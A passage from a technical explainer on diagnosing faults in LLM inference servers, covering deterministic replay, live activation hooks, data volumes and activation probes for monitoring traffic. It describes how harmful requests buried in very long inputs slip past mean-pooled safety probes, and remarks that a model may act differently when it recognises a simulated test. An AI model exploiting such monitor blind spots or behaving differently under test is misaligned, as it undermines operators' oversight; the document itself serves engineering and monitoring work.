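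Refusals of dangerous requests can also change, though rarely. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* examined 63 apparent changes in behaviour between batch conditions and judged 17 to be genuine, which implies a rate of 0.16% over the full test set.

### Servers that always add in the same order

Thinking Machines Lab solves this by making every kernel batch-invariant, so that it adds up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size. Attention over a long conversation still has to be split into pieces, so the lab fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. A cache of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

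With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. In a separate speed test on the smaller Qwen3-8B, vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

Both vLLM and SGLang now have such a mode. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* (November 2026) still describes the feature as beta. It runs on recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, and the developers have validated it on models including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, that engine's mode also works at temperatures above zero, where the same seed always produces the same reply. One of SGLang's three most common attention kernels cannot reuse cached prompts in this mode.

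Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced SGLang's mode, reported an average of 34% and recommended the mode mainly for debugging. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Throughput fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second because the engine put the whole batch through the slower kernels. In multi-GPU tests by Xin and colleagues, each output token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as normal in SGLang's mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's, though some of the worst cases came from overloaded servers with growing queues.

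Newer designs lose less speed. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel runs. Their system needed 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token when they tuned it for each load, but up to 4.17 times the tuned time when the traffic differed from what they had tuned it for. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a constant size and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. The system by Gond and colleagues generates text normally, replays each stretch of tokens in a fixed order before releasing it, and rewrites the stretch if the replay differs from the original. An operator can switch this on for selected requests only, which suits scheduled tests better than fault-finding, where nobody knows in advance which request will go wrong.

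None of these modes guarantees that a replay will match the original bit for bit. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) generated a reply with each engine, then recomputed the same positions by prefill, as a replay does. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched all 384 sets of logits with either of two attention kernels. SGLang's matched all 384 with one kernel and only 3 with the other. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of validated models, no combination of engine and kernel matched more than 192. They note that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug, since the modes may not guarantee this kind of agreement. Their own engine matched every time and comes with a formal proof, but it is slower than either engine's normal mode.

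Hardware matters too. monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a vLLM test on Nvidia's L4 chips that failed intermittently although batch invariance was on.

A deterministic mode helps most if it was already on when the fault occurred. If an engineer turns it on only for the copy, the copy becomes repeatable but runs different kernels from the live server, so a fault in the original kernels may disappear. This matters little for a fault in the weights, such as a tendency to flatter users, because rounding differences seldom affect such behavior.

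### Comparing recorded and recomputed probabilities

Replay can also show whether the server computed the reply correctly. The engineer compares the probability that the server recorded for each token with the one that the copy computes, and checks whether the differences are larger than rounding can explain. Requiring identical bits would raise constant false alarms. When Xin and colleagues used separate training software to recompute replies from a normal server, only 1% to 48% of the token probabilities matched exactly. *IMMACULATE* (2026) bases its audit on the expectation that rounding errors from the correct model follow a stable distribution, while a substituted or heavily compressed model produces clearly larger differences.

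Karvonen and colleagues need only the tokens and the seed, even if the server recorded no probabilities. Many engines sample by adding a random number *g*ᵢ, drawn from a particular distribution, to each logit *z*ᵢ and taking the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as the formula for temperature sampling. If the copy uses the same seed, it gets the same random numbers, and the score for a recorded token *t* is:

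δ = maxᵢ (*z*ᵢ + *T g*ᵢ) − (*z*ₜ + *T g*ₜ)

The score is zero if the copy would have chosen the same token. At temperature zero there is no random part, so if "Mary" has a logit of 12 and "John" has 10, as in the invented example from the first section, a recorded "John" scores 2. In healthy runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in a thousand scored above 0.15, not counting a few that the copy's top-p or top-k filter had excluded. A single score of 2 is suspicious, and repeated scores that high are strong evidence of a fault. Anthropic's top-k bug, which could drop the most probable token, should produce such scores.

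To measure how well the method detects faults, Karvonen and colleagues introduced some deliberately and calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty sample scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For a model with its weights compressed from 16 bits to 4, the AUC exceeded 0.999 with 300 tokens. Compressing only the KV cache to 8 bits was harder to detect, typically requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. An average ShareGPT reply is therefore long enough to reveal the weight compression, but the engineer usually has to pool many replies to detect the cache compression.

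An average can hide rare errors. In one test, the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random between the two most probable candidates. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score could not distinguish this bug from normal differences between types of GPU. A score that counted only the largest deviations detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

Comparing activations takes far fewer tokens. The server multiplies an activation by a fixed random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful, and stores the result as a fingerprint. The copy does the same, and the engineer measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. On matching hardware, detecting even the compressed cache required less than half a byte of fingerprints per token on average. Fingerprints do not test the sampler,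 because a server could compute correct activations and still pick the wrong token.

The two comparisons narrow down the fault. If the activations agree but the sampler should have chosen other tokens, the engineer should look at the sampling code. If the activations differ by more than rounding, the server may have used the wrong weights, a lower precision, a faulty kernel, a damaged cache or a bad chip. If the activations and tokens both agree and the reply is still wrong, the fault probably lies in the weights or in what the harness sent, and the copy's activations are worth studying.

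If the copy runs the same faulty software as the server, both may make the same mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it. Independent software avoids that problem but adds differences of its own. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that a healthy run on another engine deviated about as much as a run with a compressed cache. A suspicious session is therefore worth replaying twice, once on matching software and once on an independent implementation.

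A large deviation can also be harmless. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, using about 500,000 tokens each. Groq's output was close to the uncompressed reference, and SiliconFlow's was close to its advertised 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more, but the latter two used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their deviation. An operator who has logged the exact prompt tokens can rule out this cause immediately.

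### What a copy cannot reproduce

A fault that depends on load may not occur on a copy with little traffic. A replay processes hundreds of tokens from one conversation together, whereas the live server processed one token from each of many conversations, so the two can run different kernels. The recorded tokens may still prove that something went wrong, but to reproduce the fault, the engineer would have to recreate the batch, including its size, the order of requests and the state of the cache. Recreating it exactly would mean replaying other customers' conversations. Synthetic requests of the same lengths avoid that and may be enough if the fault depends only on sizes. Timing faults are even harder to reproduce, because a log of the inputs does not record how long each step took.

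If a defective chip caused the fault, a copy running on another chip won't reproduce it. Replaying the computation on the suspect machine helps only if the error recurs, and many defective chips fail too rarely for that. A check during the original computation is more likely to catch the error. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses a protected processor to verify the attention results that a GPU returns, within a tolerance calibrated on clean runs, and tests this method by injecting faults. The check would still miss corruption small enough to look like rounding error.

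Replay also does not reproduce a fault caused by a damaged KV cache. If the server reused a cached entry that belonged to a different text, the copy computes the correct entry from the recorded tokens instead.

Agents use tools over many steps, and the results of their tool calls become part of the context. A complete log therefore lets the engineer recover the activations at every step, even if the files and web pages have since changed. But if an intervention makes the model choose a different action, the log won't contain the result of that action. The engineer then has to run the tool again in an environment that may have changed, or simulate the result, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a simulation as a test.

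Live inspection is necessary when the record and the copy differ and the engineer can't recreate the difference, when the relevant state, such as a damaged cache, exists only on the server, or when an operator has to act before a reply is finished, because a replay can start only after the events it reproduces. If the fault appears on the copy, reading the live server adds risk for little benefit. If it doesn't, the operator can often still start by saving small fingerprints of the live activations and do the detailed reading on the copy.

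## Reading activations from a live server

Inference engines such as vLLM are fast partly because they plan the chip's work in advance and keep many intermediate results out of its main memory. Both techniques make activations hard to read. A hook that works well on a copy of the model can cut a live server's speed by more than half, or run without collecting anything. Engineers who need live activations therefore have to use hooks that fit the way the engine works.

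### Why fast engines hide activations

To produce one token, a GPU runs many short kernels, and in the simplest arrangement the CPU launches each one separately. *Foundry* (2026), a paper on starting servers faster, reports that the kernels finish so quickly that launching them can take up a significant part of the total time. Engines avoid most of this delay with CUDA graphs, a feature of Nvidia's software. The engine runs the model once while the software records every kernel launch, and can then replay them all with a single command.

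A replay works only if the operations, memory addresses and launch settings match the recording. Because batches vary in size, engines record graphs for several sizes and pad smaller batches to fit. In an example from *CoRun*, a batch of 31 tokens runs in a graph for 32 with one dummy token. Prompts vary too much in length for this, so engines commonly use graphs for decoding and launch the prefill kernels separately. vLLM records its graphs at startup, and *Breaking the Ice* (2026) found that recording time grows linearly with model size and the number of batch sizes.

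A graph also can't contain any step that makes the CPU and the GPU wait for each other, as *RoCoKV* (2026) notes. This rules out the most obvious way to read an activation, which is to copy it to the CPU's memory immediately.

Fused kernels hide many activations too, most importantly the attention weights. If a token's query has the score *s*ⱼ with each token *j* it can attend to, its weight on token *c* is:

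*p*꜀ = exp(*s*꜀) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

FlashAttention, the usual kernel for this step, keeps only a running total and discards each block of scores before the final total is known. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), a system for running interpretability tools inside vLLM, modifies this kernel to save the largest weights. It keeps each token whose share of the running total exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05. A token's share can only shrink as the total grows, so the kept tokens include every token that ends above the threshold. Since the weights sum to 1, at most 20 tokens can end above 0.05, however long the conversation is. On Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of 16,000 tokens, saving weights this way reduced throughput by 5.2%, while computing the weights a second time reduced it by 19.9%.

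GPU memory is limited too. After loading the weights, the engine reserves most of the remaining memory for the KV cache, whose size limits how many requests it can serve at once. The engine also reuses each activation's memory as soon as possible. A hook that keeps activations prevents this reuse and can make the server run out of memory.

### What an ordinary hook does to the server

PyTorch, the library developers use to write most of these models, has its own hooks. The engineer attaches a Python function to a module, such as an attention block, and PyTorch calls the function each time the module runs. The hook can read the module's inputs and outputs, but not the values computed in between.

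Replaying a CUDA graph doesn't run any Python, so these hooks do nothing during a replay. They only work if the engineer switches the engine to eager mode, in which the CPU launches every kernel separately. If a hook also copies the activation to the CPU immediately, the model has to wait for the copy.

Yu and colleagues measured how much each of these problems contributes when they tested DMI-Lib, the tool they had used on the John and Mary sentence. They ran Qwen3-1.7B on 64 prompts of 128 tokens each, first without hooks and then with several ways of reading activations. These included DMI-Lib without its GPU buffer and the built-in option of Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running open models.

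| Method | Extra time in prefill | Extra time in decoding |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |
| Hugging Face's built-in option | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| DMI-Lib without its GPU buffer | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| Complete DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |

The built-in option hardly slows the computation itself, but the model pauses for every copy. These pauses add much more overhead in prefill, which here produces activations for 8,192 tokens at once, than in decoding, which produces them for 64. Without the buffer, DMI-Lib falls back on Python functions, and at least 94% of its overhead comes from slower computation. PyTorch hooks both slow the computation and make the model pause for copies.

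*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on vLLM. With the same monitor running on Qwen3-4B, the server kept 35% to 49% of its normal throughput when a Python hook read the activations, and at least 96% when the reading step was recorded inside the graph. The monitor evaluated the activations on the GPU and did not export them, so the 96% does not include any slowdown from moving large amounts of data.

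A hook can also fail without slowing the server. If the engine loads a version of the model compiled before the engineer added the hook, the hook's buffer still contains old numbers, which the engineer may mistake for the current request's activations. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues store the current step number beside each captured activation, and their software checks that it matches the expected step. They also make sure that vLLM doesn't reuse a graph compiled without the hook. The setup instructions in *DMI*, the code repository for DMI-Lib, include turning off vLLM's cache of compiled graphs.

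A hook also misses activations when the server has cached the keys and values for the beginning of a prompt, because the server skips those tokens. Zhang and colleagues read each prompt only at its last token, which vLLM always computes.

### How DMI-Lib moves activations off the chip

DMI-Lib divides the copying into two stages. While the model runs, each hook copies its activation within GPU memory to a ring buffer, a reserved block of fixed size that the software fills from beginning to end and then reuses. An ordinary GPU kernel makes this copy without involving the CPU, so the engine can record it in the graph with the model's own kernels. When the copy is complete, the kernel writes the position and length of the data into a second, much smaller ring that the CPU can check with little overhead.

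A separate CPU thread, the drain thread, continuously checks the small ring. Once enough data has accumulated or a time limit has passed, it transfers the data to the CPU's memory while the GPU keeps computing. Other threads then match the data to requests, split the arrays by request and token, and write the pieces to a database, where the engineer can search them.

The model runs at nearly normal speed as long as the drain thread empties the buffer faster than the hooks fill it. Suppose the hooks produce 30 GB per second and the link to the CPU carries 25 GB per second. A 2 GB buffer fills in 2 / (30 − 25) = 0.4 seconds, and a 4 GB buffer in 0.8 seconds. A larger buffer can absorb a short burst, but if the excess continues, the operator has to slow the model or discard some of the data.

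The operator chooses between these by setting a policy. Under the default policy, completeness, the model waits whenever the buffer runs short of space. All the data arrives, but every user in the batch has to wait. Under the best-effort policy, the software leaves some requests out of the copy so the model does not have to wait. It can drop the requests that joined the batch last, because the older ones will probably finish sooner and give complete records. It can also keep requests that match a pattern the operator chose and drop others first. The software writes its choice into a list that the copying kernel reads on each pass, so the graph stays the same.

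On a server with paying customers, best effort is usually the better choice, even though it isn't the default. The operator can also select fewer hooks before starting the server, which avoids producing unwanted data.

### What the copying costs

Yu and colleagues first measured the overhead on batch jobs, where no user is waiting for a reply. On an Nvidia H100, they ran 500 requests sampled from ShareGPT and WildChat, another collection of chatbot conversations, through Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. With seven hooks in every layer, or 224 to 280 in total, DMI-Lib's overhead was 0.4% to 6.8%, compared with 34.0% to 59.8% for PyTorch hooks and 54.1% to 71.2% for NNsight, a research library for reading and changing activations.

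These batch tests ran on Hugging Face Transformers, which is slower than a dedicated serving engine. The same copying time is a smaller share of a slower run, so the percentages could be higher on a faster engine. The researchers also kept the database in memory. In a separate test, an in-memory database made the run 1.3% longer than using no database, and a database on disk made it 4.9% longer.

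The online serving tests used vLLM, with requests arriving at random at average rates of 1 to 256 per second. Reading one vector per layer added about 6% overhead on average under moderate load. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, took 7.3 milliseconds per output token instead of 7.0. The reported overhead was below 10% for rates up to 16 requests per second, so these figures should not be applied to a heavily loaded server, where some of the hardest faults occur.

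Overhead rises sharply once the hooks produce more data than the link can carry. In a test of prefill alone, which generates activations fastest, the overhead was 12.9% to 31.6% with a small set of hooks. With all 325 hooks on, including those for attention weights, it was 574.9% to 725.9%, so the work took roughly seven to eight times as long. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. PyTorch hooks were even slower, with an overhead of 807%. Dropping some requests from the recording reduced DMI-Lib's overhead from 692% to 55.8%, which would still be too much for most live services.

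The buffer also leaves less memory for users' requests. In compiled mode, reserving 2 GB for it on an 80 GB chip reduced the number of requests Qwen3-14B could process at once from 124 to 116. In eager mode, the number fell from 183 to 180. DMI-Lib's advertised figure of up to 98% of normal capacity preserved comes from eager mode. The share is about 94% in compiled mode, which suits a fast server better.

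Yu and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion weights, but many commercial models are much larger. The relative overhead should fall as models grow, because the work per token depends on the number of weights, which grows faster than the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has about 61,000 weights for each number in one token's residual stream across all layers, and the 70B version has about 107,000. Zhang and colleagues observed such a trend with their monitor. With 32 simultaneous requests, throughput was 96.4% of normal on Qwen3-4B and 98.6% to 99.4% on models of 8 to 32 billion weights.

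### Switching hooks on after a fault appears

Engineers would often prefer to install hooks only after a complaint, but adding a hook to a recorded graph normally requires restarting the server. Blum and colleagues found that restarting vLLM took 28 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B and 60 seconds with larger models such as Qwen3-32B, and that recording the graphs took up about 70% of this time. The server can't respond to requests during the restart, and requests in progress lose their KV caches, which destroys the evidence if a damaged cache caused the fault.

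They record the hooks in the graph at startup and keep each one switched off until someone needs it. Switching takes microseconds. With six tools active on Llama 3.1 8B, throughput was 9.7% below that of plain vLLM, and with all six switched off it returned to normal. This comes close to what LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey wanted in 1987, because the hooks are in place before anyone knows which run will fail.

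A dormant hook can still affect the computation if it sits between operations that the compiler would otherwise fuse. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tools break such fusions. Their system does not restore the fused kernel when a tool is off, so rounding may still differ.

### When reading changes the numbers

Hooks can change a model's output by breaking up fused operations. In tests by Yu and colleagues, hooks on the queries and keys of Qwen3-0.6B had this effect. Qwen3 rescales its queries and keys and encodes each token's position in them before comparing them, and the compiler probably fuses some of these steps. Hooks on the MLP, the attention values, the attention output and the final logits left the model's output bit-for-bit identical, even in bfloat16.

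These results apply to one small model and one version of the software. Another model may use different steps around its queries and keys, and another compiler may fuse different operations. An engineer can repeat the test on a copy by running the same batch with and without the hook and comparing the logits bit for bit. Comparing only the text is less sensitive, because most small changes in the logits don't change the chosen token. Blum and colleagues report that their system produces exactly the same tokens as plain vLLM when none of its tools is steering the model. This is good evidence that users wouldn't notice a difference, but it doesn't show that the logits are identical bit for bit.

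A hook that passes the bitwise test can still affect a live server, because any delay may change which requests share a batch, and rounding varies with the batch. Activation readings can vary for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues submitted each of 852 prompts twice and let vLLM batch the requests as usual. The decisions of their probe-based monitors differed between the two copies in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, the decisions agreed in all 5,964 pairs tested. A small difference between two live readings may therefore come from the batch rather than the fault.

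Hooks can also make a server faster. In tests by Blum and colleagues, Qwen3 ran slightly faster with some tools than without them, which they traced to a change in memory layout. This is harmless to users, but it shows that hooks can unintentionally affect a server's timing.

Reading activations therefore doesn't harm the model, but it can disrupt the service, depending on the load and free memory. To diagnose a fault, the engineer has to check that it occurs as often with the hooks on as with them off. If it occurs less often with them on, the hooks may be suppressing the fault while the activations are recorded.

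### Choosing a tool

Many users of vLLM want access to its activations. ProjectDMX's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM?*, a post by DMI-Lib's developers, mentions dozens of requests for this access in vLLM's issue tracker. Several tools now provide it, but their developers measured the overhead in different ways, so the figures below are only a rough guide.

| Tool | What it reads | Largest model in the test | Measured cost | Who measured it |
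|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | Most tensors outside fused attention | 14 billion weights | 0.4–6.8% in batch jobs; about 6% online | Its developers |
| vLLM Hook, version 0 | Selected states, such as queries and keys | 14 billion | 5 to 8 times the normal time per token | DMI-Lib's developers |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | 30 billion (for speed) | About 20% slower than plain vLLM | Its developers |
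| NNsight | Most tensors outside fused attention | 14 billion | 54–71% in batch jobs | DMI-Lib's developers |
| TensorRT-LLM's debug mode | Tensors inside Nvidia's own engine | 14 billion | About twice vLLM's normal time per token | DMI-Lib's developers |
| OrigaMI | Eight places in the model, plus large attention weights | 123 billion | 1.84% on average | Its developers |

The result for vLLM Hook, an IBM plug-in, is probably out of date. Version 0 copied each activation to the CPU while the model waited, and prevented the use of CUDA graphs. At one request per second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token instead of 12 to 34. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from November 2026 that keeps the graphs by default. The paper reports that this version slows decoding only slightly, but gives no figures. The new version still supports ordinary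 PyTorch hooks, but only in eager mode.

Yu and colleagues compared the debug mode of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's inference engine, with plain vLLM. At one request per second, Qwen3-4B took 9.3 milliseconds per token in debug mode and 4.5 on vLLM. Part of that difference may come from the engines themselves rather than from debug mode.

NNsight is more flexible than most of the other tools, which makes it useful on a copy. Two rival teams found it slow. Yu and colleagues found this in their batch tests, and Blum and colleagues measured a 154% increase in the time between tokens when NNsight changed a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B. TransformerLens, another research library, added 443%, and OrigaMI added 1.2%. Both teams attribute the slowdown to the loss of the engine's optimised execution, and their agreement makes that explanation more credible than either ranking alone. NNsight's developers have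 since been working on a much faster version for vLLM.

vLLM-Lens reads only the residual stream but works with the largest models. Its developers have run it on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights, across four machines. They measured the 20% slowdown on a much smaller model, OPT-30B, while reading one layer on one GPU. DMI-Lib has the opposite strengths. It reads many more kinds of activation, but a copy of its repository from July 2026 calls it a research preview and lists support only for the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families.

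vLLM has also added its own way to save hidden states, the residual-stream vectors between layers. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the page for the plug-in's code, this requires loading an extra model meant for speculative decoding, which leaves less memory for the KV cache. In a test on Qwen3-4B prefill, DMI-Lib's developers found that their own tool captured about 13 times as much data per token with 15 to 17 times less overhead.

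Each of these comparisons was reported by the developers of the tool that matched or beat its rivals, so operators should repeat the test with their own model and traffic before relying on the figures. For a quick look at a few requests on a copy, convenience matters more than speed. On a live server, the tool should at least work inside CUDA graphs and let the operator drop data under load.

### How much data there is, and what to keep

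*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) calculates the size of a recording by multiplying the number of tokens, the length of each vector, the number of layers, the number of activation types and the bytes per number. For 1,500 tokens of Llama 3.1 70B, each type of activation takes 1.97 GB. The paper's speed measurements deserve less weight because the caption of one table still contains a note to replace "dummy values" with measured results.

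Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, with two bytes per number. One residual-stream vector per layer therefore takes up:

32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes = 256 KiB per token

This recording takes up 262 GB per million tokens. A token ID fits in four bytes, so the recording is 65,536 times as large as the same text stored as token IDs.

In one test by Blum and colleagues, a server with two GPUs processed about 7,400 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B per second. Recording the model's residual stream at that rate would produce 1.9 GB per second, or 168 TB over a day. Links between GPU and CPU typically transfer tens of gigabytes per second, so storage is usually the tighter limit for the residual stream.

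Attention weights can also overwhelm the link, because their number grows with the square of the prompt's length. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so the full weights for a prompt of 1,000 tokens take up 32 × 32 × 1,000² × 2 bytes, or about 2 GB, compared with 0.26 GB for the residual stream. At 10,000 tokens, the weights take up 205 GB and the residual stream takes up 2.6 GB.

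How much the engineer needs to keep depends on the question they want to answer. The next table gives the sizes for one million exchanges with Llama 3.1 8B, at the ShareGPT average of 760 tokens each.

| What to keep | Size per exchange | Size per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, all tokens | 199 MB | 199 TB |
| One layer, all tokens | 6.2 MB | 6.2 TB |
| All layers, last prompt token only | 262 KB | 262 GB |
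| One layer, last prompt token only | 8 KB | 8.2 GB |
| One four-byte score per token | 3 KB | 3 GB |

The last prompt token is a good place to start because the model computes the first word of its reply there. vLLM Hook has a mode that reads only this token, and IBM reports that the delay it causes does not grow with the length of the prompt. This mode can't reveal a fault that develops later in the reply, so an engineer looking for one needs to read every token in at least one layer.

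The number of requests to record depends on how rare the fault is. IBM Think imagines a bank whose assistant recommends a rival's similarly named product in 1% of cases. If a fault occurs independently in a share *r* of requests, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one case is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If the fault occurs in 1% of requests (*r* = 0.01), the engineer must record 299 requests to have a 95% chance of capturing it at least once. Saving activations for all layers and tokens would take about 60 GB. If the fault occurs in one request per 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 requests and 6 TB. One example is rarely enough for a diagnosis, so the engineer would normally record several times as many requests.

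The sample should be random and chosen before the server becomes busy. DMI-Lib's best-effort policy drops data when load is high, so a fault caused by load could be missing from the recording. Dropping the newest requests first makes the sample even less representative. The operator can avoid some of this bias by selecting request numbers at random in advance, giving those requests priority, and keeping a list of everything the software drops. A small sample also limits the privacy risk, because activations can reveal what a user wrote.

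If the engineer already knows what to look for, the server can calculate a score on the GPU and export only the result. Blum and colleagues copy such results, typically a few bytes per request, when the engine has to communicate with the CPU anyway. Doing the calculation on the CPU can be very slow. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated selected features on the CPU, the server kept only 17% to 22% of its normal throughput because the GPU had to wait for each value.

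The calculation can need a lot of memory. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Blum and colleagues found that an SAE on one layer increased the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and SAEs on five layers by 13.5% to 42.8%. On Llama 3.1 70B, five SAEs occupied 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, and the server could handle about 35 long requests at once instead of 50. It is therefore usually better to run SAEs on a copy, while a probe that reads one layer is small enough to leave on for every request.

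## Watching live traffic for known faults

Once engineers know what a fault looks like, they can check every request for it with a probe, which turns each token's activation into a single score. Operators use probes to see whether a repaired fault has come back, to flag dangerous requests, and to stop a bad reply before the user has seen all of it.

### How engineers build a probe

Suppose a shop's chatbot sometimes promises refunds that the shop doesn't offer. Engineers collect several hundred replies that contain such a promise and several hundred that don't, and replay them through a copy of the model to obtain the activations. They then fit one weight for each number in the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer. If **h** is that vector for one token, the probe's score is:

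*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The product **w** · **h** multiplies each number in **h** by its weight and adds up the results. The offset *b* shifts this total, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts **w** and *b* until the score is close to 1 for examples with the fault and close to 0 for the others. The model's own weights do not change. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, a probe has only 4,097 adjustable numbers, so training one takes little computation.

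Good labels are harder to get. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a probe to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They asked GPT-4o to write training examples, but the first batch relied too much on particular words, so they changed the procedure and removed examples that a simple word count could classify. Even so, the finished probe flagged a text about someone who had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, and it stopped doing so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

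Training a probe to detect some faults requires a label for each word. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each item and labelled it as supported or unsupported. To test the labels, the researchers inserted 904 errors into Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. A probe can learn such mistakes from its training labels, and mistakes in the test labels make its measured accuracy less certain.

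The operator usually needs one verdict per request, so the software has to combine the scores of many tokens. If *z*ₜ = **w** · **h**ₜ + *b* is the raw score of token *t* in a text of *n* tokens, the common methods are:

Mean: (1/*n*) Σₜ *z*ₜ

Maximum: maxₜ *z*ₜ

Attention: Σₜ *a*ₜ*z*ₜ, where *a*ₜ = exp(**q** · **h**ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(**q** · **h**ⱼ)

In the last formula, **q** is a second learned vector that determines how much each token counts. The maximum suits a fault confined to a few tokens. Obeso and colleagues use it within each name or date, because in "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, and McKenzie and colleagues detected this best with the mean, attention and a similar weighted average. Reading only the last token consistently gave poor results.

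A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed **h**. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe reading 46 layers, with 4,096 numbers each, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. Accessing the activations inside a fast engine also reduces throughput, but with hooks that fit the engine the reduction can be less than 4%.

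### Why long inputs defeat simple probes

Google uses probes in its public Gemini service to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts. They then tested the probes on inputs of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request appeared alongside large amounts of ordinary code.

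| Classifier | Attacks missed, short inputs | Attacks missed, long inputs | False alarms, long ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum probe with 20 sets of weights | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
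| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean fails because a long input dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, every other token scores −1, and the alarm threshold is zero. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the mean is 0.1, just high enough to trigger the alarm. In an input of 900,000 tokens, it is almost exactly −1, so the alarm isn't triggered.

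Attention delays this problem but doesn't remove it. If each harmful token counts 150 times as much as an ordinary one, the harmful tokens receive 94% of the total weight in the short input. In the long input they receive less than 2%, because there are so many more ordinary tokens.

Taking the maximum prevents dilution, since harmless text can't lower the highest score. But each additional token is another chance for an accidental high score. The maximum probe in the table caught every long attack but also flagged four out of five ordinary long inputs, so it would have been useless on live traffic.

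For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise probe that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. A short harmful passage can dominate its own window, but a single odd token affects the score less than it would if the probe took the maximum over individual tokens. The false-alarm rate of 1.2% represents only about ten of 812 test inputs, so small differences in this rate between the better probes mean little.

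Training on long inputs also solves the problem, but it was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted into the chips' memory. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs with a language model, to try about 2,500 probe designs. It arrived at variants of the maximum by itself, and the best of them performed about as well as the window probe.

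### Why most alarms for a rare fault are wrong

An accurate probe can still produce mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are faulty, and that a probe detects 95% of faulty requests but also flags 0.1% of healthy ones. It will flag 95 faulty requests and about 1,000 healthy ones, so only about 8.7% of its alarms will be correct.

In general, if a share *r* of requests is faulty, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

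*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

For a rare fault, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. In this example, perfect detection would raise the share of correct alarms only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%.

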